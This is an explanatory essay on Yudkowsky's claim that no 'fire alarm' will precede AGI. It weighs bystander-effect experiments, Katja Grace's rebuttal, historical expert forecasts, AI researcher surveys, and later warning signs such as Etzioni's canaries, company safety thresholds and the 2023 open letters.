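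The paper also reports some tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. This forecast is about when AI gains that ability, before any takeoff. It extends the recent trend in METR's time horizon, although METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours. If AI could do all AI research by mid-2028, which is a much stronger assumption, the 17-month calculation would put progress at ten times today's pace by about the end of 2029.

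## Why people wait for an alarm before they act

A takeoff as short as 17 months would leave little time to prepare once it began, but Yudkowsky expects people to wait for an alarm before they prepare, and he thinks none will come. He explains this delay largely by citing a 1960s experiment in which students sat in a room filling with smoke.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) invited Columbia University students to discuss life at a city university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, smoke began to come through a vent in the wall, and the experimenters waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and others sat in groups of three with no actors.

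| People in the room | Trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If three students each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, at least one would report it in over 98 percent of groups. Someone actually reported it in only three of the eight groups. In the other five, nobody did, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 76 percent, but even 76 percent is far below 98.

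In *Beyond fire alarms*, a long reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) finds the result with the actors less surprising than the one with groups of three. Someone with two calm companions has some reason to think that nothing is wrong. In the groups of three, nobody knew anything the others didn't, yet they still kept one another from acting.

Students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. They had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to how the others reacted.

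### What later studies found

A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* looked for a peer-reviewed replication of the smoke experiment and found none. Grace describes a filmed rerun by the psychologist Dominic Abrams, who never wrote up the results but recalls that people always reacted more slowly when other people were present.

Researchers have much more evidence on the bystander effect in general, the tendency of people to do less in an emergency when others are present. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found a moderate effect that was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to step in when more people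 were present.

These findings are compatible because a crowd gives more people the chance to act. If ten bystanders decide independently and each has only a 25 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one will help is still 94 percent. The smoke experiment is unusual because the groups did worse than a single student. In a field study of shop theft described by Engineers Ireland, a theft was also less likely to be reported at all when more customers were in the shop.

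Other people's presence also seems to matter less when people feel that a problem concerns them. Chekroun and Brauer (2002) had an actor draw graffiti in a shopping-centre lift or throw a plastic bottle into the bushes of a small neighbourhood park. Bystanders were less likely to object to the graffiti when others were present, but there was no such effect in the park, where bystanders felt more personally involved.

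The smoke experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a street fight, which is hard to misread. It is probably a better guide to how they respond to AI, where the danger is ambiguous and most people don't think it is their job to deal with it.

### Pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge

Yudkowsky explains the students' behaviour as pluralistic ignorance, in which people with private doubts infer from everyone else's behaviour that they alone have them. When a lecturer asks for questions, for example, each confused student may see no hands go up and conclude that the rest of the class has understood. In the smoke-filled room, the students all tried to look calm while they checked each other's faces, so each of them saw people who seemed calm.

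EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three causes of inaction: audience inhibition (fear of looking foolish), social influence (treating other people's calm as information), and diffusion of responsibility (feeling less obliged to act because others could). In another experiment, Darley and Latané had students overhear someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see one another, so embarrassment and other people's calm are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

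An experiment with five-year-olds separated these causes more directly. According to a student journal at Bowdoin College, an experimenter spilled dirty paint water and needed someone to fetch paper towels. Children helped less when other children were free to help, but not when the others could only watch from behind a barrier. The cause therefore seems to be diffusion of responsibility rather than being watched. This complicates Yudkowsky's account, because an alarm that everyone hears may remove embarrassment and still leave each person waiting for someone else to act.

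His account of the cure depends on common knowledge. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla all work on an AI system, and each will object to its release only with the others' support. Their manager emails each of them separately to say that it is unsafe. Ann knows of the danger, but she doesn't know that Ben does. If she finds out that he got the same email, she still can't tell whether he knows that she got it too. If he doesn't, he may expect to stand alone and keep quiet. If the manager instead announces the danger at a meeting, they learn no more about the system than they would have from the emails, but these doubts disappear because they all see one another hear it.

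Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works like that announcement. He rates it as weaker evidence than smoke because he can't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire. Suppose smoke means a 20 percent chance of fire and an alarm means 2 percent. People who cared only about the fire would leave more readily for the smoke. If they obey the alarm but hesitate over the smoke, Yudkowsky says the fear of looking foolish must be holding them back. He says people mistake this fear for doubt about the fire, and compares them to sports fans who loudly predict a win but back down when offered a bet.

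### What Yudkowsky claims about AGI

Yudkowsky predicts that there will be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI", because people will be able to dispute every earlier sign. After AlphaGo, for example, he concluded that existing AI methods were more general than he had thought, but others could say that Go was easier than it had looked.

His prediction doesn't mean that nobody will see AGI coming or that concern can't grow. Yudkowsky even allows for a general panic, but he thinks something like a Hollywood film would set it off and that it would match the real timing only by coincidence. He also concedes that some future surprise might change how people think, though he can't see how. (He has a separate argument that even experts are bad at judging how close a technology is.)

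He proposes a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within a certain number of years. Then imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same figure and approves of a particular response to it. If acting would feel very different in that case, your hesitation wasn't about when AGI will arrive, because the date is as uncertain as before.

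The test is useful, but universal agreement would remove other obstacles besides embarrassment. An AI company might stop training a model if all its rivals did the same, yet have good reasons not to stop alone. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on AI safety has less of an excuse for waiting, since the work doesn't depend on everyone joining in. Yudkowsky adds that if everyone agreed, the work would probably no longer be neglected, so anyone who had waited would be too late to help much.

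### The argument against waiting

Yudkowsky was answering people who said that AGI was too far away for useful safety work yet. He used Stuart Russell's example of aliens due to land in thirty years. Anyone who proposes waiting, he argues, should be able to produce a schedule showing what to start and how long before the landing to start it. Without one, they are just procrastinating. When his institute was short of money in its early days, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" when that year came. He suggests that anyone who means to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months making the best plan they can, and publish it even if it isn't good enough.

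The comparison favors his side, because the astronomers can already see the spaceship and know when it will arrive. Work done decades before AGI might address the wrong kind of system, which can be a good reason to delay some projects. But someone who has thought it through should be able to say what they are waiting to learn.

People who prefer to wait may also trust governments to act once the signs are stronger. Yudkowsky disagrees, citing what he calls the "law of continued failure". He imagines a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for each citizen's bank accounts. After thieves reveal a hundred million of these passwords, the country won't fix the system properly, because a country competent enough to do that would never have set it up this way. He likewise expects institutions that ignored aliens due to arrive in thirty years to respond badly to an uncertain sign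 that the aliens will arrive in five.

This is too strong as a general law. A fire that killed ten people at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 helped persuade Britain to tighten its rules on flammable furniture. But by then the deaths were beyond dispute. A government with only ambiguous signs of a future disaster finds it much harder to overrule people who say there is no problem, so Yudkowsky's pessimism is more convincing in that case.

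### Whether real fire alarms work this way

Grace agrees that people are less cautious when others are watching, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In Abrams's filmed rerun, a smoke alarm rang and the participant sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then left promptly when someone in a safety vest told them to. All ten people who died in the Manchester fire had been in the restaurant. Grace quotes an evacuation expert who says customers there could see the smoke and hear the alarms, but thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for.

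This evidence is anecdotal, but Grace also sees a problem in the theory. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that everyone else thinks it is all right to leave, so the alarm hasn't created common knowledge. A group also can't share knowledge of how likely a fire is when an alarm rings, because hardly anyone knows.

She suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people up or alerting them to a fire they haven't noticed. An alarm also gives nervous people evidence they can cite besides what they smell, and its noise gives everyone a reason to go outside. In schools and dormitories, an authority has already decided that everyone must leave when the alarm rings, so people can leave without looking frightened.

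If Grace is right, the analogy with fires is weaker than Yudkowsky thought, but his prediction about AGI could still be true. Nobody has the authority to make the whole world respond to a warning about AI the way a school can empty its classrooms.

### Drills and alarms that people build

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms mainly because they have practised since childhood. On that view, people could also train themselves to respond to a chosen advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one. The reader was unsure whether this was worth doing, since people should already be working on the problem.

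Grace points out that somebody had to invent the fire alarm and teach people what it meant, so people who want one for AGI could build one. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, getting respected institutions to agree on what to do when AI reaches them, and publicising AI's progress towards them. She also imagines, less seriously, sirens that sound in every building when GPT-7 appears and stop only when authorities have checked that it is safe.

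Yudkowsky anticipates such proposals in his essay, saying that if anyone does describe an alarm for AGI, the next person to try will describe a different one. But people can agree on a signal without finding it obvious. Drivers stop at red lights even though red doesn't naturally mean "stop". Choosing a signal seems much easier than getting competing companies and governments to adopt it and keep to it when the response becomes expensive.

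Drills can also teach people to ignore an alarm. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* recalled that regular drills in a university dormitory made an alarm weak evidence of a fire, and thought this might explain why some students stayed in their rooms. Another commenter noted that almost everyone has some experience of fire, but nobody has seen a computer suddenly become far more intelligent than people. People in an AGI drill would therefore have no similar experience to draw on.

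### Concern that spreads without an alarm

Grace's main objection is that groups usually respond to danger without one decisive event. For example, someone asks whether anybody else can smell something. Another person thinks it might be smoke, a third gets up to look, and the group gradually becomes more worried or less. If one person leaves, the next risks less embarrassment by following. People only need to see a few others go first, so the group can act without common knowledge.

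The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how fragile this kind of chain can be. Suppose a room holds 100 people. One will leave without any encouragement, another will leave after seeing one person go, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everyone leaves. Now change one person, so that whoever needed to see one departure needs to see two. The first person walks out and nobody follows, although the two crowds are almost identical. (Granovetter's own example was a riot.)

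History offers some support for Grace. In the 1970s, a few scientists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Other scientists opposed this group throughout, but the concern grew and led to the 1975 Asilomar conference on how to do such work safely. Concern about the ozone layer also started with a small group. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory that certain chemicals were destroying ozone, and several countries then banned them.

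One commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* agreed that alarms are rare but saw that as the problem. The commenter doubted that people often coordinate well before a disaster, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, the Chernobyl reactor and the space shuttle *Challenger*. Neither side has counted how often gradual discussion succeeds, but the time available probably explains some of the difference in outcomes. Scientists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and countries signed the main treaty to protect it 13 years later. Engineers objected to launching *Challenger* the night before the launch. Gradual persuasion is therefore a better reason for hope if AGI is still distant or takeoff is slow. Grace herself suspects that people will coordinate too late on AI.

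She also doubts that people hold back only because they fear looking frightened. She thinks she would find it similarly hard to leave a room full of people doing a questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. People may just dislike standing out. But once a group has formed around a concern, its members can win each other's approval by voicing it, whatever outsiders think. A warning about AI may therefore be embarrassing in one company or political party and expected in another.

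### What would count as an alarm

Anyone who wants to check Yudkowsky's prediction against real events has to say what would prove him wrong. An event must meet three conditions to count as a fire alarm for AGI.

A fire alarm for AGI has to come before AGI exists. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that nuclear weapons were real, but by then the United States had already built them.

For an event to be a fire alarm for AGI, nearly everyone has to read it as a sign that AGI is near. Requiring complete agreement would make Yudkowsky's prediction impossible to refute, since a few people will dispute anything. But an event that convinced only AI researchers would be an alarm only for them, and most governments and voters might go on as before. The sign doesn't have to be accurate, because a building's alarm is still an alarm when there is no fire. A film that persuaded nearly everyone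 that AGI was close could meet this condition, even though Yudkowsky would attribute any match with the real date to luck.

Finally, people have to be able to act on the alarm without embarrassment. A minister and all her colleagues might privately believe that AGI is near, yet she might keep quiet because she expects them to call her an alarmist. After a real alarm, she could propose an expensive precaution without any of them thinking her foolish, though they might argue about the cost.

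## Why experts may not see it coming

In his fire alarm essay, Yudkowsky argues that experts can't take the place of a fire alarm for AGI, because they can't work out how far away it is. He thinks even the people building a technology often believe it is decades away until shortly before it works.

### Why distance is hard to judge from inside a field

A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows, but most people judge how far off it is by what they know themselves. In autumn 1942, Fermi's team could see how to finish a working nuclear pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A physicist who hadn't heard of the project could easily have thought nuclear energy was fifty years off. One reader of the essay replied that new AI papers were disappointing about as often as they were impressive, which would be odd if secret research were far ahead of what was published.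 That was a fair point in 2017, but the leading AI companies now publish much less.

Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work is with this year's tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go before one computer science graduate with current tools could do in a week anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier won't notice their own work getting easier, because companies pay them to do whatever is still difficult. If they wait for the work to feel easy before believing that AGI is near, they may not believe it until AGI exists.

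Yudkowsky's other reason is that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether AGI is fifty years away or two. Researchers are stuck whether they lack one idea or ten, and they can't tell how many are missing. He accepts that someone who says "fifty years" may turn out to be right, but he thinks even well-placed people can rarely predict the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead. If so, nobody should be confident that AGI is near either.

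### What Wright, Fermi and Rutherford said

Yudkowsky's best-known example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. The source is a speech Wright gave to the Aéro Club de France on November 5, 1908, reproduced by Aviation Quotations, in which he recalled the private remark as a joke about himself. But he had written in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, and he kept building gliders after making the remark. He may just have been discouraged by the tests in the summer of 1901.

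The years after the first flight are better evidence for Yudkowsky. By October 1905 the Wright brothers had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, yet American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* describes them as "still unknown to press and public". They made their first official public flights in 1908, according to Air & Space Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. For almost five years after the first flight, a sensible person could still have thought powered flight was far off.

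Yudkowsky says that in 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The physicist Leo Szilard later described the conversation. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten percent. At that point nobody had shown that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Experiments that spring suggested that it did, and Fermi began working towards a reactor. Ten percent may have been a reasonable estimate, since one in ten such possibilities should come true. (Yudkowsky also remembers Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he has lost the citation.)

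Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to the report in *The Times*, he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. He was right that this was a hopeless way to produce energy, but he wrongly assumed that there would be no other way. Szilard read the report and soon thought of the chain reaction. Rutherford may have been less certain in private. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, recalled Rutherford telling him that this research might one day matter to the country's defence.

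All three remarks are famous because they look foolish now. Wright's appears in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, next to a prediction in a 1903 *New York Times* editorial that a flying machine might take up to ten million years. Such examples can show that well-placed people sometimes miss a breakthrough that is only a few years away. But Yudkowsky also claims that this happens "very often", and three cases that are famous for being wrong can't establish that.

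### Forecasts that came out well

Some forecasts of new technology have been good. In 1941 a secret British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was possible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, about a year and a half after that date. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, and one did in 1997.

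Even for AI as a whole, an early forecast was right. Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, and most thought something like human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That was a safe answer, but it shows that AI forecasters have not always been too optimistic.

Kurzweil had a steady trend to extend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) points out that long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has also been very regular. The British committee had no trend, but its members knew roughly what a bomb needed and what they still had to make. AGI forecasters have plenty of trends, but they don't know what score on any of them would amount to AGI, and they have no agreed design to show them which parts are missing. The committee's forecast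 was also secret, so it couldn't warn the public.

### A die with twenty sides

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay offered a way to see how a good forecaster could give no warning at all. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1. If E is the expected number of rolls, you always make one roll, and 19 times out of 20 you are then back where you started:

E = 1 + (19/20) × E, so E = 20

If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it comes up 1, the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even after 100 failures or just before the roll that succeeds. If each roll stands for a year of research, a forecaster who said "twenty years" every year would be right on average, though about half of all waits would end within 14 years and about 8 percent would last more than 50. On this model, AI researchers might have been reasoning perfectly well when they said for decades that success was twenty years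 away, though people often mock them for it.

The example assumes that everyone knows the odds, that the odds never change and that nobody learns anything from a failed roll. Suppose instead that AGI needs three successes in sequence, each with a one-in-twenty chance per year, and that everyone can see when each one happens. The expected wait starts at 60 years, drops to 40 after the first success and to 20 after the second. Forecasters could then give some warning, though the last success would still come without warning.

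Failures can also be informative. If the die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 200, the expected wait starts at 110 rolls. After 20 failures, the die is more likely to have 200 sides, and the expected wait rises to about 149 more rolls.

If AGI were like the simple die, the forecast date would move one year later every year. AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in December 2024. When a small group that first answered in 2016 was asked again in 2019, its date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes this change as not statistically significant.

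The simple die can't produce an 18-year drop in little more than two years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers evidently thought they had seen progress. It is less clear that they had worked out what it meant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 specific tasks that were in both surveys, such as folding laundry. Their expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the expected date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. People who built their forecasts up from particular tasks would probably have been more consistent. Many respondents may just have had a stronger general feeling that AI was moving fast.

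### What nobody could do within two years

Yudkowsky once listened to a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly.

One expert said that a robot would not be able to put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no program would get 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. Guessing gets half of them right, and the best programs at the time scored 50 to 60 percent.

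Both predictions held. Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that one of the two years was left, so the period ended around late 2018. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71 percent on a standard set of Winograd schemas in February 2019, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90 percent later that year. The panellist was right by about a year at most. The dishwasher prediction was much safer. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher by itself, though a company's video doesn't show how reliably the robot can do this.

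Yudkowsky was more interested in the panellists' silence than in their answers. He thought that if they knew enough to rule out AGI for decades, they should have been able to list much easier things they could rule out for two years. Another reader objected that people can make useful long-range predictions without being able to make short-range ones. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many of its customers will die this year without knowing who will die next week. This works when the outcome is the sum of many small events. If AGI depends on a few discoveries, a forecaster has nothing to average over, and Yudkowsky's challenge is fair.

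### Two questions with very different answers

Yudkowsky also cites the 2016 survey as evidence that experts were guessing. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and those answers gave the same chance within 122 years. (Yudkowsky's figures are 44 and 121, perhaps because he counted from 2017.) Since jobs are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. He concluded that the researchers couldn't make the estimate and had said what sounded respectable.

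A reader suggested that the order of the questions was the cause. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for a job they expected to be among the last. Someone who had just answered 90 years for that job would find it hard to answer 45 years for all occupations.

| Survey | All tasks, 50% date | All occupations, 50% date | Gap |
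|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has appeared in every survey, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. They mention the order of the questions as a possible cause, and also that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question was only about when they could.

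The 2016 figures suggest that people predict later dates when they think about a real job, even before they reach the question about all occupations. North American respondents thought that machines would do every task within 74 years but that automating AI researchers would take 124. They gave retail salespeople earlier dates than surgeons, so they weren't simply giving each job a later date than the one before. They may have thought harder about AI research because they knew it well, or overrated the difficulty of their own job.

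Other changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023 Grace's team asked some people for the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. The first question produced an estimate of 17 years and the second 34. So Yudkowsky was right that researchers had no firm estimate, whether or not they were trying to sound respectable.

AI Impacts' latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after people had answered it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of those invited responded, and that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal AI Impacts used to build its list. If progress depends on the best-informed groups, the survey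 is probably missing many of the people whose views matter most.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how quickly AI would pass tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

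*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. The median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

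Other forecasters expected progress too soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need them. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Hinton and Musk were making forecasts about whole jobs, which involve regulators, customers and rare emergencies. A program can pass a test without dealing with any of these. So even a forecaster who underestimates how quickly AI will gain new abilities could overestimate how soon those abilities will have practical effects.

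People can also call a forecast wrong too early. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the end of 2025 the group expected this to happen later. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only "slightly shorter". Then METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. In November they all expected that, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed things down, a company would probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over the best human team working without AI.

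These forecasters study AI timelines for a living, and they called the speed-up "very unexpected". They changed their forecast after an outside group looked at one company's internal data, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's point about who knows most. But METR's estimate is rough, so the new forecast could also be too fast.

### Why people can explain each milestone away

Yudkowsky thinks that even an astonishing feat by an AI won't settle whether human-level AI is near, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. They will often be right. Suppose researchers believe that ten tasks each need 100 units of ability, when the tasks really need 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190. The researchers are right on average, but AI will first master the task that needs only 10 units, and anyone who concludes from this that AI has reached 100 greatly overestimates its ability.

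By the time AI reaches 100 units, it has mastered five of the tasks, all of them easier than the researchers had thought. A sceptic who said "that one turned out to be easy" after each success would have been right all five times, even though the AI's ability had grown tenfold since the first.

Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue as an example of a milestone that deserved to be discounted. Some people had expected that beating the world chess champion would require progress towards AGI, but IBM did it with methods of little use outside chess. He gave AlphaGo more weight because its methods were more general, and AlphaZero's later success at other games supports that judgment. But he admitted in 2017 that he didn't know whether a computer champion at Go was a sign of AGI within ten years.

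The same thing happened with Winograd schemas. The researchers who reached 90 percent suspected that programs were using accidental clues in the wording. They wrote a larger set of questions with fewer such clues. The best program scored 79 percent on it, and people scored 94 percent.

This kind of discounting is less convincing when one system passes many different tests. Deep Blue's victory was little evidence of what machines could do in translation or medicine, but a single language model can now do both and write software too. It would be a strange coincidence if each of these tasks had its own shortcut and one model had found them all. Sceptics can still point out that companies train their models for the most closely watched tests.

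Yudkowsky seems to have expected that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would be harder to dismiss than other milestones. He joked that such an AI would convince leading scientists that AGI was near, by which time it would already be AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart to many people in 2022, and one reader returned to the essay to ask whether that made it AGI. Researchers still disagree about whether its successors are AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed, while 52 percent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

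## Warnings from 2023 to 2026, and whether any worked as an alarm

Yudkowsky expected that if people tried to describe a fire alarm for AGI in advance, each would describe a different one. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made an early attempt to describe one in 2020. AI companies have since set thresholds, and several events between 2023 and 2026 have looked like the alarm to some people.

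### Etzioni's canaries

In an article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni named four advances that he thought would warn of human-level AI, much as a canary's death once warned coal miners of bad air before it killed them. A critical reply on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, reprints the whole article.

Etzioni wrote that one warning sign would be a version of Amazon's Alexa able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He had tried a version of the trophy question from the Winograd schemas on Alexa, which couldn't answer it, though research at his own institute was already ahead of that example. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could hold the kind of conversation he had described.

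Another canary was human-level driving. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and the company's studies report fewer injuries per mile than with human drivers. But the taxis run only in areas Waymo has prepared for, so LeCun could still say in November 2026 that no car drives itself in all conditions. This milestone has been reached if human-level driving means driving as safely as a person, but not if it means driving everywhere a person can.

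Another of Etzioni's proposed warning signs was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. In 2024, Google reported a study in which actors playing patients had text consultations with its program and with primary care doctors. Specialists rated the program higher on most measures, but no AI yet does a doctor's whole job.

His remaining canary was an AI that frames its own learning problems instead of solving ones that people have set up. Anthropic came close in April 2026, when it asked Claude agents to work on the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours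 of combined work, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

One of Etzioni's four canaries has died, and whether the other three have is debatable. Etzioni thought that when a canary died there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He didn't say how many years that meant or who would declare the canary dead. His critic on LessWrong answered that an AI able to do a doctor's varied work would already be close to human level, and that the preparations might take many years. The critic compared Etzioni's plan to funding public health agencies only after a new disease has begun to spread.

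Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggested a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts list milestones on the way to some advance and draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A milestone with many arrows leading out makes a good warning sign, because several other abilities may follow soon. A later book version calls the method a prototype. The method could produce better warning signs than one person's intuition, but the experts would have to agree about the arrows.

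### Thresholds and measurements

AI companies have written warning signs into their safety rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for several dangerous abilities, including self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI is then supposed to halt development until it has adequate safeguards.

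The fivefold test could come too late. If progress started at its 2024 pace and sped up as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, it would be five times as fast after about 15 months and ten times as fast after 17. By the time a company had waited for several months of fivefold progress, the pace would be more than ten times that of 2024. An AI could become a superhuman researcher well before that, but it would be much easier to dispute whether it had.

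OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and two days later it began releasing a restricted version to customers. The threshold led to action, but over hacking rather than AGI. Companies can also rewrite their rules. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

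Measures of automated AI research are more likely to detect the start of a takeoff. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before changed several forecasters' minds. But nobody had agreed beforehand what a company or government should do if the pace of progress doubled.

| Signal | What it detects | Who decides that it has fired | What follows | Time it would leave |
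|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni's canaries | Human-level conversation, driving or medicine, or AI that frames its own learning problems | Nobody in particular | People design off-switches and set limits | "Ample", with no figure |
| OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement (2025) | A superhuman AI researcher, or fivefold faster progress | OpenAI | OpenAI halts development until it has safeguards | Perhaps none, if OpenAI waits for the fivefold test |
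| Measures of automated AI research | How much of the work AI does, and how fast models improve | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | Nothing fixed | Over a year, if the 17-month estimate is right |

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

ChatGPT made millions of people aware of what language models could do. In March 2023, four months after its release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company announced such a pause.

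In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hinton had just left Google, and told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

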